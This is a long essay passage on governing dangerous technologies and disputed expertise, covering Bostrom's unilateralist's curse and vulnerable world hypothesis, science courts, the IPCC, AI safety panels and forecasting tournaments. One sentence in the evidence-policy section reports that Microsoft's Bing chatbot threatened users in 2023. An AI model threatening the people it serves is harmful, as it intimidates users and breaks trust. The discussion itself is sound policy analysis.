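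Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions already deal with the problem in many fields. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to find them. A city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over other countries' objections. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where no later check exists. In the 1920s, for example, governments had little ability to catch the harm done by lead in petrol. The case for central control is therefore weaker where someone else can reliably stop a bad idea later, because letting many people try it does little harm.

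### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The unilateralist's curse concerns people who mean well. Three years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considered what happens when some people do not, or when circumstances push ordinary people and governments towards disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

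Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

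Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. In "easy nukes" (Type 1), anyone can cause mass destruction. Suppose a person could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it despite the threat of punishment, about 8,000 people worldwide would do so. In "safe first strike" (Type 2a), powerful states have strong reasons to attack, for example because whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's weapons. In "worse global warming" (Type 2b), huge numbers of people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. In "surprising strangelets" (Type 0), an experiment destroys the planet even though everyone had good reason to think it was safe.

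Bostrom argues that the world would need far more effective preventive policing and global governance to guard against most of these dangers. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would check the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alert an officer if it found any. If this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. A global authority would ensure that every state policed its own population and would forbid states to use the most destructive weapons. It would not have to be democratic. For the purposes of this hypothesis, one dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

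Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work. States have spent decades trying to reduce the risk of nuclear war, with limited success, while a blogger could explain a new way to cause mass death within days of its publication. Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused. Forethought makes a similar argument for an international AGI project, which could slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken if it had a monopoly.

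Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and that a surveillance system on standby would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate. That would spread the authority to block its use, but vetoes cause delay, and the system might need to work within hours. He makes no overall recommendation, and says the hypothesis supports more surveillance and global governance only in proportion to how likely it is to be true.

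The economist Robin Hanson doubts both the danger and the remedy. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has seen no data showing that the damage small groups can do is growing. He also fears that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy, partly because equally extreme cases count against strong government. His first point is good evidence against a steady trend but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since a black ball would by definition be unlike earlier inventions.

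Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Cheap vaccines or protective equipment might defeat an engineered virus, and a state that could watch everyone might have little interest in preventing a pandemic, just as governments keep wasteful farm subsidies because a small group benefits. Readers replied that Bostrom was analysing surveillance more than recommending it, and that inventing a defence is different from delivering it worldwide before an attack. Both replies are fair, but neither answers Tabarrok's doubt about what a state would do with the power.

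States have sometimes given up a technology without a world government. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States used weather modification during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses, and research seems to have declined since. This is encouraging, though weather modification offered much less military advantage than a safe first strike would. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangers lie. Such a map would let governments control fewer technologies, but drawing it would require much of the foresight that Collingridge thought people lacked.

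Central control also does little about "surprising strangelets", because even people cooperating perfectly would decide to go ahead. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the bomb laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The report on them still called further work on the question "highly desirable". If the calculations had been wrong, an independent check might have prevented a catastrophe, but having a single project would not have.

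The hypothesis therefore makes a stronger case for narrow controls than for watching everybody. Bostrom suggests starting with measures such as background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines to make it. Such measures restrict who can carry out a dangerous step but leave people free to criticise the rules. They would not stop someone who could build a weapon from household materials, but the case for a much more intrusive system depends on evidence that such a weapon is likely.

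### When the evidence is itself dangerous

The need for secrecy can also be a reason to limit who may examine a decision. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. Bostrom notes that they had little reason to listen unless Szilard explained the danger, but explaining it spread the idea.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, at first kept quiet about the same discovery. When war broke out in 1939, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the American project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but he could not take back what he had disclosed.

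But secrecy also protects bad decisions. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Its staff believed that nuclear secrecy let a small security elite make policy without proper public scrutiny. Their complaint was reasonable, but they could have made it without explaining how the bomb worked. Their choice also illustrates the curse, because one magazine's judgement was enough to release a mechanism that four governments are thought to have known and kept secret.

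Showing the evidence to a small group is often a good compromise. If each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a dangerous method, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten reviewers and 63 per cent with a hundred. The benefit of extra reviewers grows much more slowly if they tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, a hundred reviewers are only about a fifth more useful than ten. So for very dangerous material, a few reviewers with different methods are better than a crowd, provided the decision-maker does not choose them. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals adopted a version of this, agreeing to screen papers that could help someone make a weapon and to seek outside advice on them.

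### Asking for more proof

A company can use the language of open criticism to keep selling a dangerous product. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which industries fund doubtful research, publicise the remaining uncertainty and ask governments to wait. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues set the 1965 and 1990 statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's AI bill, and ask readers to guess which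 is which.

These precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but they do not show that sceptics about AI regulation are wrong. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real. Someone could also list scares that came to nothing, where the people who asked for proof would look wise. The evidence in the tobacco case was also unusually strong, since the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. A better test of sincerity is whether the people who ask for more evidence help produce it.

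Companies often have reasons not to record or disclose the dangers of their products. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns staff against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They also point out that Microsoft never published a full account of why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. If regulators wait for evidence that only the company can supply, the company can delay them indefinitely by withholding it.

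Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection sooner. They list 15 such measures, and would give regulators the full documents and the public redacted copies. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. Their argument is persuasive for a handful of large developers, which already promise to do much of this work. It would be less persuasive if the rules reached small companies, or if nobody in government had time to read the reports.

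### Who should bear the burden while a challenge is pending?

Somebody has to decide what happens while a review is under way. A developer gains by prolonging the review if work can continue in the meantime, while a rival gains by objecting to every launch if work has to stop.

Suppose someone claims that a method awaiting publication is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is right, *H* the harm that publication would then do, and *C* the cost of a needless pause. If a review during the pause would settle whether the claim is right, pausing is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*H* + *C*). If the harm would be £50 million and the pause costs £2 million, the challenger has to show only about a 4 per cent chance of being right. If the review drags on until the pause has cost £50 million, the pause was worthwhile only if that chance was above 50 per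 cent. A long pause should therefore require much better evidence than a pause of a week.

When a product is already in use, however, the harm it does and the losses from pausing it both grow with time. Delay therefore makes a mistake in either direction more harmful, but it is no reason to change the standard of proof. Whether or not the product is in use, whoever holds the evidence should have to produce it. A developer should not win by keeping its test results secret, nor should a government win by refusing to show its reasons to any independent judge.

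The table of five laboratories suggests a way to combine a quick veto with a fair decision. Any one laboratory could stop a publication for a month, after which a majority would decide whether to publish. If no laboratory changed its estimate, 58 per cent of good publications would be delayed by a month, but the majority would block only 3 per cent of all good publications for longer. It would also let through only 3 per cent of harmful ones. A laboratory that repeatedly stopped good work could lose the right to do so.

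The danger the government described on 12 June 2026 might have justified a short stop of this kind, but the order set no deadline for anyone else to confirm it.

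## Should experts argue before judges or write a joint report?

A short stop is useful only if somebody can settle the disputed facts before it ends. A government can have opposing experts argue in public before judges, or ask a group of experts to write a joint report. Either way, somebody other than the official in charge judges the facts, and the official still decides what to do about them.

### Kantrowitz's proposal

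In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who headed an industrial research laboratory, proposed an institution for judging scientific disputes. Jurs explains in *Science Court* (2010) that Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", which depend partly on unsettled science and partly on politics or morals. Governments usually referred these decisions to a committee of scientific advisers. Kantrowitz thought the members had often made up their minds beforehand and were not publicly accountable. He wanted to separate the scientific question from the political one, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish the findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

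In 1976, President Ford's administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, to plan a test of the idea. By then a journalist had mockingly named it the *science court*. Mazur, a sociologist who had independently proposed a similar idea, served on the task force. In *The Science Court* (1993), he recalls that the name caused trouble almost from the start because it made people think of Galileo's judges.

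*Science Court Experiment* (1976), the task force's interim report, sets out the procedure. A government body that has to make a decision brings the issue to the court and pays for the hearing. The court invites groups on each side to submit proposals for arguing the case, and picks an advocate for each side from among them. The judges are established scientists from related fields, who can follow the argument but haven't taken part in it. A referee with no stake in the outcome keeps order.

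Before any hearing, each advocate writes a list of factual statements, and the other accepts or challenges each one. Accepted statements go straight into the findings. The two sides then try to narrow their disagreements, and only those that remain go to a public hearing, where each side cross-examines the other. The judges publish an opinion on each challenged statement, or report that nobody knows enough to give one.

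The judges rule on questions of fact and do not recommend a policy. In Mazur's example, they could rule on whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but they would have no special standing to decide how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity.

This design meets three of the four conditions for a working challenge: opponents have a right to object, they can question each other's evidence, and someone other than the decision-maker rules on it. It falls short on the fourth, that the ruling has consequences, because a minister could read the findings and ignore them.

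About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the plan's most famous critic and ended up supporting a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a trial run. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president, and his administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz later concluded that both politicians and scientists in Washington had been unwilling to create an institution "that might not be easy to control".

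### The Minnesota power line

The nearest thing to a full trial was in Minnesota, where two electricity co-operatives planned to run a 400-kilovolt line from a coal-fired power station in North Dakota across about 170 miles of the state. According to MNopedia's *Power Line Controversy*, farmers objected to towers about 180 feet high in their fields, which they said would obstruct irrigation and make aerial spraying dangerous. They also said that the planners had overstated the need for electricity and that the high voltage might harm people and livestock. A state council held hearings, rejected the health claims and approved the line. The state's supreme court upheld the approval on 30 September 1977.

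Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court for a dispute over a power line. *Chronology of Power Line Controversy* (Helland 1978), a memo for state legislators, records how close the two sides came to agreeing. On 19 November 1977 the line's opponents accepted the idea without insisting that construction stop. On 30 November the co-operatives building the line rejected it and suggested a scientific advisory committee instead. They changed their minds on 19 December, but the next day the opponents decided to take part only if construction stopped. The opponents did not come when the governor's office held a meeting on 17 January 1978 to start choosing the advocates. That day, state troopers were injured and 14 protesters were arrested near the route.

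The court never met. The line went into commercial operation in August 1979, and by 1983 vandals had brought down 16 of its towers.

Tripp, who farmed in the area and had joined the protests, explains in *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980) why the farmers distrusted the offer. The court would have considered only health and safety and would have had no legal power. The farmers would have had to stop protesting while it sat, and the co-operatives would have finished the line before it reported. Tripp adds that the co-operatives had bought equipment before their own members heard of the plan, and that officials and judges decided not to stop the line because of these sunk costs, an effect Collingridge would have called entrenchment.

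Tripp does not mention the month in which the opponents had accepted a court without a halt. Helland also records that the co-operatives promised to correct any hazard that came to light, even if that meant dismantling the line. Their construction permit already required them to do so. On paper, a finding against the co-operatives could therefore have forced them to take down the line, but the farmers had good reason to doubt that anyone would do this once it was finished. A halt of a few months with a fixed end date would have tested both sides' sincerity, but nobody seems to have offered one.

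Health was only one of the farmers' complaints. Even if the judges had found the power line perfectly safe, they would not have shown that Minnesota needed the electricity or that the towers should be built in the middle of a field.

Some of the health dispute did suit a science court. Tripp cites studies by the researcher Andrew Marino as evidence of damage to the nervous system. Marino had been warning about New York power lines, which carried alternating current, but the Minnesota line carried direct current. Whether his results applied to Minnesota was a narrow technical question, and scientists from a neighbouring field could have judged the arguments.

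### Smaller trials

Mazur had already tried the first steps of the procedure on the New York dispute. He asked Marino and a colleague, Robert Becker, to list their factual claims, and sent the list to the scientists who thought the lines were safe. They replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote them, and their opponents found the new version much better. During three years of controversy, the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their differences directly. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that it was possible to isolate the facts in dispute.

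Kantrowitz ran hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth. One subject was whether chemicals leaking from a waste dump at Love Canal, in New York State, had made residents ill. Another was whether the "Star Wars" missile defence system could work.

Mazur reports that in all these exercises, the two sides disagreed about less than they had thought. Nobody could settle the few disagreements that remained, usually because the data did not exist. He concluded that the court did not need judges. A referee could help the two sides list what they agreed on and what they did not, and officials could use both lists. Anthropic and the Commerce Department did something like this in private in June 2026, when they went through Amazon's evidence together. Some researchers go further and design a joint study with their opponents. This is called adversarial collaboration, and the next section covers it.

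Mazur's lists are useful and take few resources to produce, but his case for dropping the judges relies on a few university exercises on subjects with limited evidence. Sometimes the evidence is good and one side will not admit it. In 1965, a referee who merely recorded that the tobacco industry still disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer would have helped the industry to delay.

*Which Scientist Do You Believe* (Field, 1995) notes that agencies in the United States and Canada had tried similar procedures, with neither great success nor dire consequences. One of these was the public board of inquiry at the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1980 a board of three outside scientists held a public hearing on the sweetener aspartame and advised the agency not to approve it until further animal tests had ruled out a risk of brain tumours. The board's advice was not binding, and the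 following year a new commissioner overruled it and approved aspartame.

The geographer Robert Kates had thought Kantrowitz's idea worth trying before he took part in a science court that the Federation of American Scientists organised to inform the World Bank about a policy on global warming. In *Science Court*, a letter to a science magazine, he says he came away "much discouraged" and complains of the court's "litigious, adversarial nature". In his view, scientists may be drawn to a theory by how they would like the world to be, but most eventually give way to evidence or admit that they do not know. This is one participant's opinion of one hearing, but it suggests that the calm of the university seminars may not last once money depends on the result.

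### Objections and replies

Critics had raised most of their objections before anyone ran a trial. Barry Casper, a physicist who later ran for office alongside Tripp, argued that choosing which facts matter is already a political choice. Mazur replies that the trials never had serious trouble separating facts from policy. One can ask whether the Love Canal chemicals made people ill without deciding what to do for the residents. Mazur is right that people can state a factual question neutrally once they have chosen it, but Casper is right that the choice is political. In Minnesota, the governor chose health and safety, and the farmers wanted to discuss more than that. As a remedy, Field mentions the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's proposal to give the people affected by a decision a say in framing the questions.

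Finding judges is also hard. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably formed a view of it. Judges from neighbouring disciplines are less likely to have done so, but they understand the dispute less well and may share the specialists' mistaken assumptions. Field would let the two sides choose the panel, as businesses do in arbitration.

Other critics objected to the contest itself. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because it is designed to be fair. Advocates also want to win, which can harden their positions. Kantrowitz thought the contest was the main advantage. In AIP's *Funds per physicist drop at PhD-granting universities*, a page of physics news from May 1976, he argues that people could not dismiss the court as one more panel biased towards the establishment,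 since each side would have attacked the other's claims under fair rules. The written exchange in New York supports his view, because the claims became more moderate and more precise as the sides answered each other. The World Bank hearing is evidence against it. Exchanging lists before a public hearing may provide most of the benefit.

The biologist Barry Commoner called Kantrowitz's plan for a science court a serious attempt to bring back authoritarianism in science. Others feared that the public would read a cautious finding as the final word, and that scientists who held the losing view would lose their funding. Kantrowitz (1977) replied in *Science Court Experiment* that the judges' findings would hold only until new evidence appeared. He had also agreed, in a letter that AIP printed in August 1976, that the court must never recommend a policy, because doing so would destroy its influence.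 These rules would limit what a finding officially meant, but newspapers would still report that one side had lost. A joint report carries the same danger, and often a greater one, because readers may never see the losing argument.

Kantrowitz also denied that Minnesota had shown the idea to be a failure, since the court never sat. As the proposal's chief promoter, he claimed that it had succeeded twice elsewhere. He said the mere threat of a science court had brought experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies had then changed their advice. He also said a federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

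The hardest problem may be getting people to take part. In every case Mazur knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be pushed into one. Field adds that people with a weak case have good reason to prefer judges who do not understand the subject. A government that wants science courts would therefore have to require participation or make it a condition of getting a permit.

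### How the climate panel writes a report

Experts who write a joint report have to agree on a text rather than win an argument. The best-known reports of this kind come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the world's governments launched in 1988. In *Challenges to Authority*, Carr and Rubenstein describe it as a body of volunteer scientists who periodically assess the state of research, and whom many people have come to see as the single authority on climate change.

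Governments first agree on an outline for an IPCC report and nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose among the nominees. The authors write a draft from published research, and outside experts comment on it. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft. The authors have to answer every comment, review editors check that they do, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments. Finally, government delegates go through a short summary line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend to make sure no sentence contradicts the chapters.

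IPCC authors use fixed terms to express uncertainty. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, and "likely" means at least 66 per cent. They also grade their confidence in a finding by the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Under the IPCC's rules, they should describe competing views that have significant scientific support.

This gives critics more access than most official advice does. But governments take part in approving the summary. Hai's *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* studied records of these negotiations and found that states try to shift the assessment of the scientific consensus towards their own bargaining positions in climate talks. In 2014, for example, some delegations forced the removal of figures comparing the emissions of richer and poorer countries from a summary. The figures stayed in the full report, where fewer people would see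 them.

Mistakes can also get through the review process. One chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report gave 2035 as a date by which the Himalayan glaciers could disappear, which was far too early. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors had not dealt with their doubts properly. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010.

Experts who must all sign a joint report may leave out whatever they can't agree on. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the authors saw no good way to estimate it. They said so, but a planner who copied only the numbers would have missed the worst case. The 2021 report described that case separately, and its authors said they could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

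A split between experts can matter more to a planner than their average. Suppose five authors put the chance of an accident at 1 per cent and five put it at 21 per cent. If they publish only the average of 11 per cent, they report a figure that none of them believes. They also hide that one side must be badly wrong, and that finding out which may be very valuable.

Some panels publish their disagreements in their reports. Field cites a 1993 report on risk assessment from the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. The report contained dissenting opinions and separate majority and minority recommendations. *Science* covered this as news because the academy's committees usually try to reach consensus.

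### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and produced about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to genetic engineering. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. For each major study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups to criticise the drafts. The panel did not have to agree, and the published reports stated that its members did not necessarily endorse the contents. The staff set out several policy options and the probable effects of each, without choosing between them.

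The office could therefore publish work that powerful people disliked without needing unanimous agreement on the text. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged the prospect of a near-perfect missile defence in space too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office refused.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said it was too slow, often taking more than a year over a report, and that other bodies could do the job. Some had also distrusted it since the dispute over missile defence. Congress stopped its funding, and it closed in September 1995. The complaint about speed was fair, because legislators often have to vote before a careful study is ready. But Congress lost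 technical advisers of its own and had to rely more on agencies and companies whose claims it was supposed to check. Since 2002, Congress's audit office has revived some of the work.

The office's board had equal numbers from each party, which kept one party from controlling it but didn't protect it once a majority wanted to withdraw its funding. Any body that advises its funders has this weakness, however well it treats dissent.

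### Two panels on AI

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated advisers to comment on drafts of the first edition. The writers have the final say, and the advisers do not approve the text line by line as IPCC delegates do. This makes it harder for governments to weaken the report, but it also gives them less reason to feel bound by it. The United States did not endorse the second edition.

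The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that its contributors disagree about many things. The first edition, for example, describes some experts as thinking it implausible that people would lose control of AI systems, some as thinking it likely, and others as thinking it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. An official who reads this learns that there is no consensus to rely on. It would help more to know how many experts held each view and what evidence would change their minds.

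An annual report on AI is also partly out of date soon after it appears, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. A system released in June, such as Fable 5, needs an assessment within days, and a hundred authors cannot write one that fast.

The UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their task is to assess existing research and present a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it.

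These rules should make the members' backgrounds more varied, though people from 40 countries may still have learned from the same few papers. The rules do not make it easier to agree on a text. If the members settle for sentences that all 40 can accept, governments will learn little about the risks that matter most. The IPCC's published comments and the academy's minority opinions are good models for the members.

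### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, challenged the climate consensus with a report by five authors he had chosen, all well known for doubting parts of the mainstream view: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They met without public notice and wrote the report within a few months. They argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive cuts in emissions might do more harm than good. The Energy Department published the report on 29 July. On the same day the Environmental Protection Agency cited the group's work in a proposal to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars.

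Wright presented the report as an attempt to balance the debate and said he had not controlled its conclusions. The argument for balance has some merit. A large consensus can form too early, as Zollman's models show, and a critic should not need the majority's permission to publish. Some of the group's points also had mainstream support. For example, the IPCC had concluded in 2021 that some climate models overestimate the rate of warming.

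More than 85 scientists responded in early September with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of misrepresenting and selectively citing research. Later that month, a National Academies committee concluded that the evidence for the 2009 finding had become stronger. The Energy Department had also invited public comments, but Wright disbanded the group before it had published a reply.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two campaigning organisations, had sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed the law because officials were taking advice in private from people with an interest in the result. It requires most outside committees that advise the government to announce their meetings, hold them in public, keep minutes and release their papers. Their membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of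 view represented". On 30 January 2026 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had broken the law in how it set up and ran the group.

Those who had objected to the report won their case six months after it came out. The report was meant to support repealing the 2009 finding, and in February the agency repealed the finding anyway, basing its decision on a reading of the Clean Air Act instead of on the group's science.

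The balance rule is also hard to enforce. The act does not define which points of view count, and some courts have refused to apply the rule because they saw no standard to judge by. An official could satisfy a crude version of it by adding one mainstream scientist to a panel of five critics. Equal numbers could also be unfair if nearly all the researchers in a field agree. Judges can apply the rules on open meetings and papers much more easily, and those rules allow outsiders to see whether a committee considered the other side.

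### What makes a challenge fair?

Wright's five authors were one-sided, which is not wrong in itself. Every advocate in a science court is one-sided, and so is a red team, a group assigned to attack a plan or an estimate. Intelligence agencies sometimes use red teams, and in 2017 Koonin proposed a similar exercise for climate science. A red team would criticise a consensus report, a blue team would reply, and the exchange would continue in public. In 2025 Wright set up only the red team, and another agency used its work before anyone outside the government could answer.

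The way an official picks a panel also affects how much we can learn from its verdict. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an accepted finding is badly wrong. A varied panel would condemn the finding 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 10 per cent of the time if it was right. If that panel condemns it, the chance that it is wrong rises to about 30 per cent. Now suppose the official picks known critics, who would condemn the finding 95 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 90 per cent of the time if it was right. If they condemn it, the chance rises only to about 5.3 per cent, because they would probably have condemned it either way.

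Hand-picked critics may still make good arguments. If one of them finds an error in a calculation, anyone can check it, so it doesn't matter who chose the critic. An official can use such a panel to find possible mistakes, but should not treat its overall conclusion as a second opinion. The same applies to a panel of people who all helped to write the original report.

A critic can also show in advance that the result is open by choosing a test that could prove the critic wrong. Around 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the standard records of global temperature, assembled a team at Berkeley to rebuild them with new methods. Part of the money came from a foundation linked to Charles Koch, an industrialist who had long funded opponents of climate policy. The team published its data and computer code, and found that the land had warmed about as much as the existing records showed.

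The Energy Department could similarly have had its five authors exchange lists of factual statements with five scientists the other side chose, then published the statements both groups accepted before anyone argued about the rest. *Credible Climate Planning* describes the American dispute over climate change as "akin to a religious war", and even a short list of agreed facts would have been of some use. Judges from neighbouring fields could then have ruled on the remaining claims before the environment agency cited any of them.

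## Can forecasting tournaments show whose predictions to trust?

In the 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock asked experts for probabilities and waited to see what happened, whereas a science court would have had them argue before judges. By 2005 he had results for 284 experts, who on average had done little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

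In a forecasting tournament, many people put probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once they know the answers. Nobody has to find a judge whom both sides trust, which science courts found hard to do. But the method works only for questions that will have a clear answer, and it helps a decision-maker only if the answer comes soon enough.

### Why honest probabilities score best

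Most tournaments use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let *p* be the stated probability of an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better.

Suppose an event does not happen. A forecaster who gave it a 90 per cent chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.36. Both leaned the wrong way, but the more confident one pays more than twice the penalty. If the event had happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers.)

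The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the penalty they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.21. If they exaggerate to 90 per cent, they expect 0.25. A penalty equal to the plain distance between *p* and *o* would encourage exaggeration. The same person would expect 0.42 for an honest answer and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

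This reasoning assumes that forecasters want a low average score. If only the winner gets a prize, bold forecasts become more attractive, because someone who exaggerates their confidence and gets lucky will often beat someone who is honestly unsure.

A few questions aren't enough to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 70 per cent chance to events that happen 70 per cent of the time, and another always says 60 per cent. The first forecaster's squared error (Brier score) is lower by an average of only 0.01 per question, while luck typically shifts the difference on a single question by about nine times that much. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance.

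### Writing a question that can be settled

A tournament question should name the event, a deadline and the source that will settle it, so that people with opposing views would agree afterwards on the answer. If organisers asked "Will criminals misuse Fable 5?", people would argue about what counted as misuse. Organisers could instead ask whether, by the end of 2027, a US court will convict someone of an attack for which, according to the judgment, Fable 5 wrote the code.

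A precise forecasting question can be a poor measure of the danger it is about. Police catch few computer criminals, and trials are slow, so the answer to "Will anyone be convicted?" could easily be no even if misuse were common. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking several questions about the same danger, such as how many incidents companies report and how much insurers pay out.

### The Good Judgment Project

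In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament. Five research teams submitted daily forecasts on a total of about 500 questions like those intelligence analysts face, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone. IARPA compared each team's forecasts with the plain average of a control group's forecasts.

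Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and collected more than a million forecasts. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the project beat the control group by about 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other four teams. A newspaper columnist reported that the best volunteers had also done about 30 per cent better than professional analysts who could read secret material. Later reviewers have argued that much of that gap came from the way the project combined its forecasts.

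The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so it could test what helped. About an hour of training in techniques such as starting from how often similar events have happened improved scores by around 10 per cent. In the first year, teams that shared information were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone, according to the book.

After that year the organisers called the most accurate 2 per cent of volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams with each other. About 70 per cent kept their place from one year to the next, whereas most would have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which defines superforecasters in much the same way, cites research that found their lead lasted for several years.

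The project also improved on plain averaging by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushing the result away from 50 per cent. The last step can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose four analysts start at even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70 per cent. Someone who saw all four pieces would multiply the odds to get (7/3)⁴, or about 97 per cent. But if the analysts had all read the same report, 70 per cent would be right, and pushing the average further would make it worse.

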